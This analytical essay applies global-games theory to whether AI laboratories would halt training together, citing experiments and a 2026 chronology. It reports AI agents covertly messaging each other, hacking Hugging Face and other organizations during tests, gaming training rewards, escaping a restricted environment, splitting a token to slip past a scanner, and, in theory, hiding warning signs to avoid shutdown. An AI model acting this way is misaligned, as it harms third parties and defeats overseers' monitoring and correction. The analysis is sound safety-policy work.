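With a cost of 0.7, even an actor that is certain the shutdown will succeed gains only 0.3 by halting. If *f*, the payoff from continuing while the shutdown succeeds, is also 0.3, the actor gains just as much by continuing. This is a serious problem for the AI version of the model, because much of what a laboratory gains from a halt is probably the avoided catastrophe, which benefits it even if it keeps training. A government could lower *f*, for example by refusing contracts to laboratories that kept training after the others had stopped.

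Halting remains a strategic complement as long as *f* is below 1, because each extra halt makes participants more likely to receive their additional benefit. If *f* is above 1, perhaps because the last laboratory still training wins everyone else's customers, each halt gives the remaining laboratories another reason to continue, and no laboratory halts, whatever its cost of halting.

### When one halt may be enough

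The formula assumes that no single actor can change the outcome. A laboratory whose own halt would be decisive has a reason to halt even if holdouts benefit just as much. *Coordinating Climate Action Under Uncertainty* (Smyrniotis, 2022) models two countries deciding whether to cut their carbon emissions. Success is worth 1 to each country, whether or not it acted, and each country that acts pays a cost. If the damage to the climate is moderate, action by one country is enough, so their actions are strategic substitutes and each would rather leave the work to the other. If the damage is critical, both must act, so their actions are complements, and if it is worse still, even joint action fails.

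Each country has a slightly noisy private reading of the damage. Smyrniotis proves that if both costs are below 0.25 and the noise is very small, both countries act throughout the critical range. The elimination of strategies starts at the border between moderate and critical damage. A country whose reading is exactly on the border considers moderate and critical damage equally likely. Its action is decisive if the damage is moderate and the other country does nothing, or if the damage is critical and the other country acts. In the worst case, the other country acts only on readings below the border. The first country's action is then decisive whenever the true damage and the other country's reading fall on opposite sides of the border, which happens a quarter of the time. A country with a cost below 0.25 therefore acts at this reading whatever it expects the other to do, and the argument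 then extends to higher readings.

This result does not require a danger level at which a country would act regardless of what the other does. But it leaves several equilibria in the moderate range, where either country may act while the other free-rides. If one country's cost is above 0.75 and the two costs add up to less than 1, the lower-cost country acts alone in the moderate range, and the critical range has several equilibria instead. Smyrniotis links this to an older finding that conditions favouring a single outcome when actions are complements have the opposite effect when they are substitutes.

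Other mixtures of the two are harder to solve. Smyrniotis recounts that Karp, Lee and Mason studied a global game with congestion in 2007, and that Hoffmann and Sabarwal later argued that the 2007 proof of an equilibrium was incomplete. Bunsupha and Ahuja then found an equilibrium in which players switch between the two actions infinitely many times as their signals rise, so no single cutoff separates the actions.

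Smyrniotis's result means that free-riding need not prevent two leading AI laboratories from halting together, provided that the cost of halting is low enough. The limit is 0.25, far below the cost of 0.7 in most of the earlier examples. If both laboratories had a cost of 0.7, neither would halt in the range where both needed to halt.

### If everyone shares the ruin

In the global games discussed so far, actors become more willing to halt as the danger grows. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which the size of the disaster does not affect the incentive to deploy first. The first player to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) pays an investment cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the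 follower expects −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same for both and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds *I*.

Suppose that π is 0.8 and *I* is 10. Each player then rushes to deploy if the prize is above 12.5. When *D* is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 37.5. In the range between these values, which the paper calls the "suicide region", players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a warning shot raised their estimate of *D* to 1,000, the upper limit would rise to 262.5, but players would still deploy for any prize above 12.5. If a player also thought that its rival's system had only a 0.7 chance of being safe, it would deploy first for any prize, even with *D* at 100, to prevent the riskier launch.

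The cancellation depends on a player that waits still facing the full risk of disaster because its rival deploys anyway. The paper explicitly treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. It contrasts this with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race starts and cooperation can be stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the first mover's advantage.

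Suppose instead that a player thinks its rival will also wait with probability *q*, and that neither suffers a disaster if both wait. Deploying first is then better only if πV exceeds I + q(1 − π)D. If *q* is one half, the prize must be above 25 when *D* is 100 and above 137.5 when *D* is 1,000, so a warning shot would delay deployment after all. The warning shot could also raise *q*, since each player would know that the other had seen it, and this would delay deployment further. The disaster cancels out completely only if each player is certain that the other will not wait, and the fact that a disaster would ruin both is not enough to make them certain.

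*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also has winner-takes-all cases in which a catastrophe harms everyone, but there the size of the catastrophe can stop the race. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced gets there first, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, which costs both states *C* times the value of a safe win. A state that pauses develops more slowly but safely. If the states are level and the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, its formulas give three ranges:

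- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to match the other.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

These payoffs meet the requirements of a global game because racing is dominant when *C* is low, pausing is dominant when *C* is high, and in the middle range each state does best by matching the other. The paper assumes that both states know *C* and leaves differing beliefs about this cost to future work. If each state instead had a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *C*, Carlsson and van Damme's theorem implies that both would pause when *C* is above about 2.9, the point above which pausing is the best reply to a rival equally likely to race or pause. That threshold would still be too high, because both states do better pausing together than racing together at any positive *C*. If the loser of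 a safe race kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the limits of the middle range would fall to 0.8 and 5.9, and the global-game threshold would fall to 1.7.

The two papers differ mainly in what one actor can achieve by holding back. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses alone still has an 18 percent chance of building a safe system first. Its pause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, which makes pausing alone worthwhile when *C* is high enough. But "pausing" here resembles slow, careful development more than a halt. A state that stopped completely would have no chance of winning and would not reduce the risk from its rival. Racing would then be the best reply to a rival that races at any *C*, and the upper dominance region would vanish.

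The paper also argues that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence is mostly open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. These show that more people are worried but can't establish whether a government would put *C* at 1 or 10. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

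### Who would halt alone?

Elimination can start from above only if at least one actor would halt alone at some extreme danger level. Smyrniotis restates Carlsson and van Damme's theorem in a form that requires only one of the two players to have such a level, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. If everyone knew that a particular laboratory would stop at extreme danger whatever its rival did, the rival would have a reason to stop at slightly lower danger levels, and elimination could proceed from there.

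Anthropic was once a candidate for this role because it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

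This change suggests that halting alone costs a laboratory more when its rivals are close behind. The moratorium model predicts the same pattern. The table gives the values of *C* above which each state pauses, on a scale where racing instead of pausing adds 0.15 to a state's capability:

| Leader's advantage | Leader pauses if the other pauses | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses if the other pauses | Laggard pauses alone |
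|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any *C* | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A clear lead therefore makes the leader much more willing to pause alone, but it also makes the laggard less willing to join in.

A laboratory refuses to stop alone in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so the policy change does not show which game the laboratories are in. It is stronger evidence against an upper dominance region. Anthropic might still halt alone if its model were about to escape, but its rivals now have less reason to count on that, and they have seen that a laboratory can withdraw such a pledge. A legal duty to stop at a specified danger level would be harder to withdraw.

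### Errors that laboratories share

The many-actor model assumes that the actors' errors are independent, so the share that halts depends only on the true danger. Laboratories that hire the same evaluator, or run the same tests on similar models, will share some errors. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.1, each laboratory's own error is tiny, and nobody can tell how large the shared error is. With a cost of 0.7, there is still one equilibrium, with a signal cutoff of about 0.7, because a laboratory at the cutoff still has no idea how its reading ranks among the others. But the shared error moves all the readings up or down together, so the halt fails 16 percent of the time at a true danger of 0.8 and succeeds 16 percent of the time at 0.6. If the errors were small and independent, it would always succeed at 0.8 and always fail at 0.6.

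If all the laboratories can read the evaluator's report, the report is a public signal, and there may again be several equilibria. If the report has an error of 0.1, the laboratories' own tests must have an error of 0.025 or less to guarantee a single threshold.

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI investors. Because these systems share training data and have similar designs, they give more weight to common information, which makes multiple equilibria and coordinated runs more likely. The paper assumes that AI investors have more precise public information relative to their private information, but does not derive this from how the systems work. The assumption fits laboratories that read the same evaluation better than laboratories that unknowingly make the same mistake, because laboratories unaware of a shared error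 cannot use it to predict what the others will do.

### Tests of unknown quality

In the games so far, every actor knows how accurate the tests are, but nobody knows how accurate a test for AI misalignment is. Ui's *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2024) studies players who do not know the quality of their signals and judge each action by its worst case. It shows that a signal of unknown quality can have a different effect from one that everyone knows to be poor.

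In an AI version of his opening example, a design has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. A laboratory that halts gets 2 if the design is dangerous and more than two thirds of the laboratories halt, and −1 otherwise. One that continues gets 0. If everyone knows that the tests are worthless, all halting and none halting are both equilibria. If the tests could instead be anything from worthless to perfect, the only equilibrium is that none halt. A laboratory with a reassuring result continues because it fears that the test is accurate and the design is safe. A laboratory with an alarming result also continues, because it fears that the test is worthless, in which case half of the others would have reassuring results and continue, which is enough to make the halt fail.

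Ui also analyses a game in which the payoff from halting is θ − 1 + *l*, where *l* is the share of the others that halt. Suppose the laboratories' shared starting belief is centred on 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If they know that the tests have an error of 0.95, his equation implies that they halt at readings above about 0.15, because they rely mostly on their starting belief, which favours halting. They halt only above 0.50 if the tests are nearly perfect, or if the error could be anywhere from near zero to 0.95. Poor tests therefore make these laboratories more willing to halt only if they know the tests are poor.

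If actors judge each action by its worst case, ambiguity generally favours the action with a constant payoff. For laboratories in the basic model, that action is to continue training. For customers deciding whether to abandon an AI service, it is to leave. An incident report of doubtful quality could therefore encourage laboratories to keep training and customers to leave. Worst-case reasoning is an extreme form of caution, and managers who averaged over the possibilities would react less strongly.

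### When AI systems influence the evidence

An AI system may also affect the evidence about itself. In the partially observable off-switch game, a human can switch off an AI system that may know things the human does not. Even if the human is perfectly rational and the system shares the human's aims, the best joint strategy sometimes requires the system to avoid shutdown. For example, if the system knows that an alarming log entry has a harmless cause, but the human would switch it off on seeing the entry, both are better off if the system carries on without consulting the human. More communication never worsens the best result the two can achieve together, but adding a limited channel can make the system defer to the human less often.

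A misaligned system would have a stronger reason to avoid shutdown, and could do so by hiding warning signs. Suppose the laboratories' tests are otherwise very accurate, but every system conceals enough to lower its laboratory's reading by 0.1. If the laboratories do not suspect this, a halt with a cost of 0.7 takes hold only at a danger of 0.8. If they know the size of the distortion, they can correct for it, and the threshold returns to 0.7. If they know only that some distortion is possible, they have the problem Ui describes, and the worst case for a laboratory considering a halt is that the other laboratories have seen reassuring test results.

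### Is private noise the right kind of doubt?

All these versions assume that each actor observes the same danger level with some error. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves that other kinds of uncertainty, just as small, can select other outcomes. If a player could rationally choose any of several actions, then for each of those actions a slight change in the player's beliefs makes it the only rational choice. That action remains the only rational choice after further small changes in beliefs.

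The two-laboratory game with dominance regions below 2 and above 8 illustrates the theorem. With private noise, the threshold is 5, so both laboratories continue at a danger level of 4. Suppose instead that both know the danger is exactly 4, but there is a 5 percent chance that a secret government order forces laboratory A to halt. If there is no order, A's computer emails B's to say so, and the computers confirm each other's messages in turn until one gets lost. The first email has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and each later email is a third as likely to get lost as the one before it.

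At a danger of 4, a laboratory halts if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to halt. If B receives nothing, there is an 84 percent chance that A is under orders, so B halts. If A is not under orders but gets no confirmation, there is a 75 percent chance that its own email got lost and B will halt, so A halts too. The same reasoning applies after any number of emails, so whenever the exchange breaks off, both laboratories halt at a danger level where they would continue in the global game. If the exchange never breaks off, the absence of an order becomes common knowledge and both outcomes are possible again.

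Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction survives small errors about players' beliefs only if it holds for every outcome the players could rationally reach. In the two-laboratory game, the only such predictions are that both laboratories continue below 2 and both halt above 8. Repeating the game does not solve this problem, because Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure alone are the unique outcome under some slightly different set of beliefs.

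One objection is that the theorem allows for too many kinds of doubt. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that the theorem relaxes essentially every assumption about payoffs that the players hold in common, which is a more demanding test than many settings need. In the example, the argument could not start if it were common knowledge that there was no secret order.

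Morris, Shin and Yildiz trace equilibrium selection in global games to rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it assigns to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponents'. They prove that each player has only one rational action if all the players are nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, nearly certain that the others are too, and so on. The theorem can therefore apply even if no one can identify a literal noisy signal. For laboratories, it depends on whether each thinks it is as likely as not to be more alarmed than its rivals, and whether all of them know this about one another.

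Rank beliefs of one half may not hold for AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as signs that each thinks their own company would handle AGI more safely than its rivals would. Each may also think their company takes warnings more seriously. If each of the two laboratories gives the other only a 25 percent chance of being the more alarmed, and both know this, the threshold rises from 5 to 6.5. With a 75 percent chance, it falls to 3.5.

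## Do people and AI agents play as the model predicts?

The equilibrium threshold depends on what each actor believes about the others. To test how people form these beliefs, economists have paid students to play global games, and one study used simple learning programs instead. In most of these experiments, players choose between a safe action with a fixed payoff and a risky one that pays only if enough others choose it too. In the AI shutdown version, the risky action is a halt, meaning a pause in training new models.

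### Currency attacks with students

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, had 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona play a currency-attack game, not described to them as one, in groups of 15. Each student made ten choices in each of 16 rounds. The safe action paid 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. The risky action paid Y, a random number between 10 and 90, if enough students chose it, and nothing otherwise. The number of students needed fell as Y rose. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of it. In the AI version, Y is the danger level and the safe payment is what an actor gives up by halting.

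Among students new to the game, 92 percent of strategies fitted a sensible threshold, with the safe action at low readings and the risky one at high readings. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems because, as Heinemann and colleagues point out, a threshold is also the best reply to people who choose at random, so students can use one without reasoning through layers of beliefs.

The position of the thresholds is a better test. The table gives the average threshold in the last four rounds of each half. The efficient threshold equals the safe payment.

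| Safe payment | Students needed when Y is 50 | Predicted, private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 5 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

Thresholds rose with the safe payment and, in most cases, with the number of students needed, as the theory predicts. With private signals, thresholds were close to the predicted values when the safe payment was 20. When it was 50, students took the risk at clearly lower readings than predicted, nearer the efficient threshold. AI laboratories that behaved like these students would halt later than was best for them, but sometimes earlier than the model predicts. But no group settled on an outcome that needed more than 12 of its 15 members, so laboratories might still fail to coordinate on an efficient halt that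 required almost all of them.

Public information did not make attacks less predictable, even though the theory allows several outcomes when everyone sees Y. The range of Y in which attacks sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded was 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 with private signals. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes predictability as about the same in both conditions. Public information also lowered the level at which attacks began to succeed by about 2.5 points.

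Even for an observer who knew all the payoffs, it was still hard to predict a new group's threshold, the value of Y at which attacks began to succeed. When the safe payment was 20 and an attack needed the higher number of students, the threshold was about 33 in one group and 48 in another, although both had public information. With private signals, it ranged from 38 to 50.

### Learning from losses

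The theory derives its threshold by eliminating strategies in rounds. *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) tested a two-player game that needs only four rounds. The risky action paid 80 if both players chose it and nothing to a player who chose it alone. The safe action paid between 50 and 90, and each player had a private signal of the amount. Elimination leaves only the safe action at every signal, although both players would usually earn more if both took the risk.

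Students played 50 rounds, each time with a random partner from a group of eight. At the signal most favourable to the risky action, they chose it 33 percent of the time overall but only about 12 percent in the final rounds. They took about 30 rounds to reach the predicted outcome. Their written comments gave no sign that they had reasoned by eliminating strategies. They seem to have stopped choosing the risky action because they kept getting nothing for it.

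In a second version, Cabrales and colleagues cut the payoff difference between the better and worse actions by 60 percent without changing the model's prediction. Only four of eight groups converged on the safe action. Two converged on the risky one, and two were still mixed after 50 rounds.

AI laboratories will not get 30 attempts at a halt. If they learned the way these students did, they might at first be more willing to halt than the theory predicts, then become less willing each time they halted alone. In the currency experiment, however, students' behaviour changed little after the first few rounds. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) also found aggregate behaviour in one-shot coordination games fairly predictable.

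### More accurate signals

The clearest conflict with the theory concerns the accuracy of private signals. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino (2020) had 202 students play in fixed pairs for 50 rounds. The risky action cost 18 and, when θ was between 0 and 100, paid θ if both students chose it. The efficient threshold was therefore 18 and the risk-dominant threshold was 36. The theory predicts that players will use the risk-dominant threshold when signals are almost perfect.

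*Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, by Szkup and Trevino, reports a later experiment in which 104 students chose how accurate a private signal to buy. The thresholds in the last column of the table come from pairs in which both students bought similar levels of accuracy, with neighbouring levels grouped together.

| Error in signals | Predicted threshold | Observed | Observed when students also stated their beliefs | Observed when students bought their accuracy |
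|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1) | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| Medium (10) | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 | 26.4 |
| Large (20) | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 | 58.5 |

In theory, less accurate signals should have made the students bolder. They knew that θ averaged 50, well above the cost, and they should have relied more on that average when their signals were noisier. Instead, they were boldest when their signals were accurate. When they saw θ exactly, more than 77 percent of them used the efficient threshold of 18.

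Szkup and Trevino attribute this to the students' beliefs about their partners. Students with accurate signals thought their partners were more likely to take the risk than the theory implies, and students with noisy signals thought they were less likely. The students judged θ fairly well. Their beliefs about their partners were also close to what the partners did, so the optimism was self-fulfilling. The evidence on beliefs is thin because only 58 students stated theirs.

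If managers of AI laboratories behaved like the students, more accurate private tests would lead to earlier halts, whereas in the many-actor model without a public signal, the accuracy of private tests does not affect the threshold. But the students played in pairs, and it may be easier to stay optimistic about one partner than about four rival laboratories.

About a third of the students bought more accurate signals than was optimal in theory, and about a third bought less accurate ones. When both members of a pair bought accurate signals, they coordinated successfully in 74 percent of the cases where neither could succeed alone, compared with 15 percent when both bought inaccurate ones. Szkup and Trevino suggest that students who were already inclined to take the risk also bought better information, so the accuracy itself may not explain the difference. Similarly, if the AI laboratories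 with the best evaluations were the most willing to halt, this would not prove that the evaluations had made them willing.

Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, found that people buy too much information whether deciding alone or with others, but rely too heavily on private information only when deciding with others. This overreliance could limit the influence of a published incident report. In a CESifo working paper, Heinemann and a co-author report that people use their private signals even in a game that rewards only matching one another, where following the public signal alone would work better. They calculate that if people think only two steps ahead about each other, a more accurate public signal always raises expected welfare, which weakens Morris and Shin's argument that publication can do harm.

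The evidence still favours using public signals for coordination. According to Cabrales and colleagues, Cornand (2006) added a public signal to the currency experiment and found that players relied on it more than on their private signals.

### Costly restraint and early signals

In one respect, public goods experiments resemble an AI shutdown more closely than the currency games do. In these experiments, everyone benefits if total contributions reach a threshold, whether or not they contributed, just as holdouts would benefit from a halt that prevented a catastrophe.

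In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the players knew the threshold. Groups were generally less likely to succeed when the threshold was uncertain, especially when players did not know even the probabilities of different thresholds. AI laboratories are probably in this last position, since they cannot know how many of them must halt. Groups did better under uncertainty when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. An early public commitment by one laboratory might also help.

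Stangenberg and Xu studied a similar game in which players could gather information, and found that letting players see who was gathering it improved collective action. Laboratories might therefore benefit from knowing which rivals are testing for a danger, even before results are available.

There is less evidence about delay. Cabrales and colleagues mention an experiment by Costain and others in which players moved one after another and the outcomes clustered at two extremes. Cabrales and colleagues also describe a six-player game by Brunnermeier and Morgan that ended when the third player left. The first three to leave earned more the later they left. Players left sooner when they had better information about the others. The game rewards leaving before the others, so it resembles a bank run more than an AI halt.

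### Learning programs

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, had programs play the currency attack using Q-learning. Each program starts with no information about the game and keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action at each signal. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random, less often as play continues. Yang simulated 1,000 sessions for each setting.

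The programs could converge on attacking even when they had no information about the state of the economy. By contrast, in an experiment by Kim and Palfrey that Yang cites, human players who had common knowledge of the payoffs coordinated on an attack only 12 percent of the time.

With inaccurate private signals, the programs attacked less often than the theory predicts but more often than people do. With accurate signals, they could settle on a threshold so low that they lost money on average. Yang attributes such errors to the programs' learning from a running average of past profits, which can be a poor estimate of what an action will earn once the other players have settled on their strategies.

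The programs also responded to information differently from people:

| Change | Theory | Students | Q-learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate private signals | Higher threshold in these experiments | Threshold falls or stays level | Higher threshold |
| Public instead of private information | Several thresholds possible | Slightly lower threshold, about as predictable | Higher threshold, less predictable |

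If Q-learning programs decided when laboratories halted, publishing the evidence could delay a halt, whereas it made students attack slightly earlier. Yang also found that the programs sometimes coordinated on irrelevant news. But Q-learning is a poor guide to how a language model would advise a laboratory, because the programs learn only by playing the same game repeatedly, while a language model can reason about the other players before the first round.

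### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people raced to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

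The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of the data from 338 participants, the most reliable pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

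The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant only if the analysis included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without them). When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

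One would expect players in an assurance game to copy a rival's caution, but people may also do so to reward or punish a rival they will meet again. The experiment did not let anyone stop the race, and each player's risk fell only on that player. It therefore gives some evidence that competitors respond to each other's behaviour, but it does not test whether they would join a halt to avoid a shared disaster.

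### From students to laboratory heads

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to AI than their size. Students in Frankfurt earned about €17 to €22 on average and could not lose their own money. A laboratory that halted alone could lose customers and staff permanently. Its managers might be less willing to take that risk than the students were to take theirs, so the students' early attacks are weak evidence that laboratories would halt earlier than the model predicts.

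The students also knew their payoffs, how many participants an attack needed and how accurate their signals were. After each round, they learned whether an attack had succeeded. Governments and laboratories would have to guess most of this, and they might learn little about why a halt had failed.

Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, tested games with unequal players. Morris and Shin's rule of thumb assumes that each player considers every possible share of the others acting equally likely. It matches the global-game prediction only when players are equal. When they were unequal, the rule predicted individual choices better than the global-game prediction did, so it may also be the better guide to AI laboratories of very different sizes.

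## Do the AI pauses of 2026 fit the model?

Several times in 2026, AI laboratories paused tests, training or in-house use of a model because of safety concerns, though no pause covered all of a laboratory's work. Their behaviour offers a more direct test of the global-games model than experiments with students.

If laboratories keep going mainly because they are afraid to stop alone, we would expect a laboratory with only private evidence of danger to carry on. We would also expect halts to cluster after a public disclosure, and laboratories to cite their rivals' conduct when they explain their own. These predictions are loose readings of the model, not theorems. For example, an actor in the model halts without any public report if its private signal is alarming enough.

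### From private logs to public reports

The best-documented case began inside OpenAI in May. AI agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a security tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, but staff on duty decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. The security team repaired it, and testing resumed because the leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' messages.

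A week later, the agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass a hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July after another alert. On 20 July it connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Each company had held part of the evidence, much like the ten laboratories with one test result each.

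OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, encouraged other laboratories to run similar reviews. Meta disclosed a breach in early August, and Google confirmed one in September after press reports. Anthropic also found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

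The table lists what each company had, when the public learned of it and what halted. A dash means no halt is known to be tied to the event.

| Date in 2026 | Private evidence | When it became public | What halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic: records of a breach that nobody had noticed | September | – |
| February | Anthropic: a model in training was gaming its rewards | 31 August | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
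| April | Anthropic: records of another unnoticed breach | 30 July | – |
| April | Anthropic: faulty training environments | 31 August | Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month |
| May | Google: a breach during testing | September | – |
| Spring or early summer | OpenAI: a model got round its restrictions during in-house use | 20 July | OpenAI suspended in-house use, then restored it |
| Late May to early July | OpenAI: the agents' message board and internet access | August | – |
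| 16–21 July | Hugging Face: an intrusion; OpenAI: its agents' role | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | OpenAI stopped the test runs, then other research runs that used tools |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic: three breaches | 30 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, internal ones briefly, and some training for several weeks |
| Early August | Meta: a breach during testing | Early August | – |
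| August | OpenAI: its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | 7 August | OpenAI paused some Astra work, paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run |
| 12 September | No new evidence | Leaders of four laboratories endorsed a slower pace | – |
| September | OpenAI: a model evaded safeguards and reached the internet | September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models |
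| 30 November | No incident, according to Anthropic | 30 November | Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining until January |

### Halts that nobody outside knew about

OpenAI stopped the runs more than three weeks after the June alert. There is no sign that its managers weighed the danger and decided that the losses from stopping alone would be too great, even though the delay resembles a laboratory's decision to continue on private evidence. The people who saw the message board did not convey its significance to those who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

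Anthropic had even less of a private signal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither the company nor its models' victims had noticed the breaches before the last week of July. Global-games models assume that each actor has read its signal, but nobody had examined Anthropic's log. These months without a halt were failures of detection, so they are not evidence of whether the laboratories were afraid to stop alone.

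When laboratories did notice a problem, they often halted work without publicizing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training in February because the model had learned to exploit flaws in how it earned rewards. In April, the company froze changes to the environments in which it trains models by trial and error, and found problems in more than 10 percent of those environments. That month it also began a security drive, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers and stopped work on most new product features.

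OpenAI also suspended in-house use of a model designed to work unattended for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the model spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment so that it could post its results to a public website. Another time, it split a password-like token in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI built new safeguards and restored access before the public heard about any of this. Together with the test runs that OpenAI stopped on 19 July, before it knew of its link to the Hugging Face attack, this makes five halts on private evidence. The claim that private evidence alone produces no halt is therefore false.

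Most of these halts were probably worthwhile whatever rivals did. A laboratory whose model cheats in training has a worse product until it repairs the training, and customers do not leave over a pause they never hear about. When a laboratory loses almost nothing by halting alone, private evidence is enough to justify a halt in the two-laboratory game too. Anthropic gave up more for its security drive, but the drive also protected the company's own systems. The coordination problem arises only for halts that weaken a laboratory's position against its rivals, such as delaying its main training run.

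### The weeks after disclosure

The halts did bunch together. OpenAI and Anthropic have described four between January and mid-July, and eight between 19 July and 18 August, counting each paused activity separately. Of those eight, five were at OpenAI and three at Anthropic.

Some of this bunching reflects when companies disclosed their pauses. Anthropic described its February and April pauses only on 31 August, while explaining its response to the breaches. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) calls the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, although a month earlier the company had described suspending a model's in-house use. Laboratories may have made other pauses without disclosing them, so the count before July could be too low.

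The disclosures also differed in their effect. Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July did not connect the attack to OpenAI, and no laboratory is known to have halted because of it. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations on 23 July, within two days of learning what OpenAI's models had done. A letter to the company from US congressman Casar (2026) dates the start of its review to the same day. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes the review as a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

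This case best supports the idea that publication leads to halts, because Anthropic seems to have acted before it found its own breaches. But Anthropic writes only that it paused these evaluations "after the incidents", so it is unclear how much its own findings contributed. OpenAI's disclosure also contained information that mattered to any laboratory testing models in a similar way, so Anthropic would have had good reason to check its test environments even if OpenAI had told it in confidence.

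### Four endorsements in nine hours

The events of 12 September come closer to changing only what the laboratories knew about each other. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei published an essay that morning arguing that laboratories needed to pace AI development. Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the essay's direction was correct.

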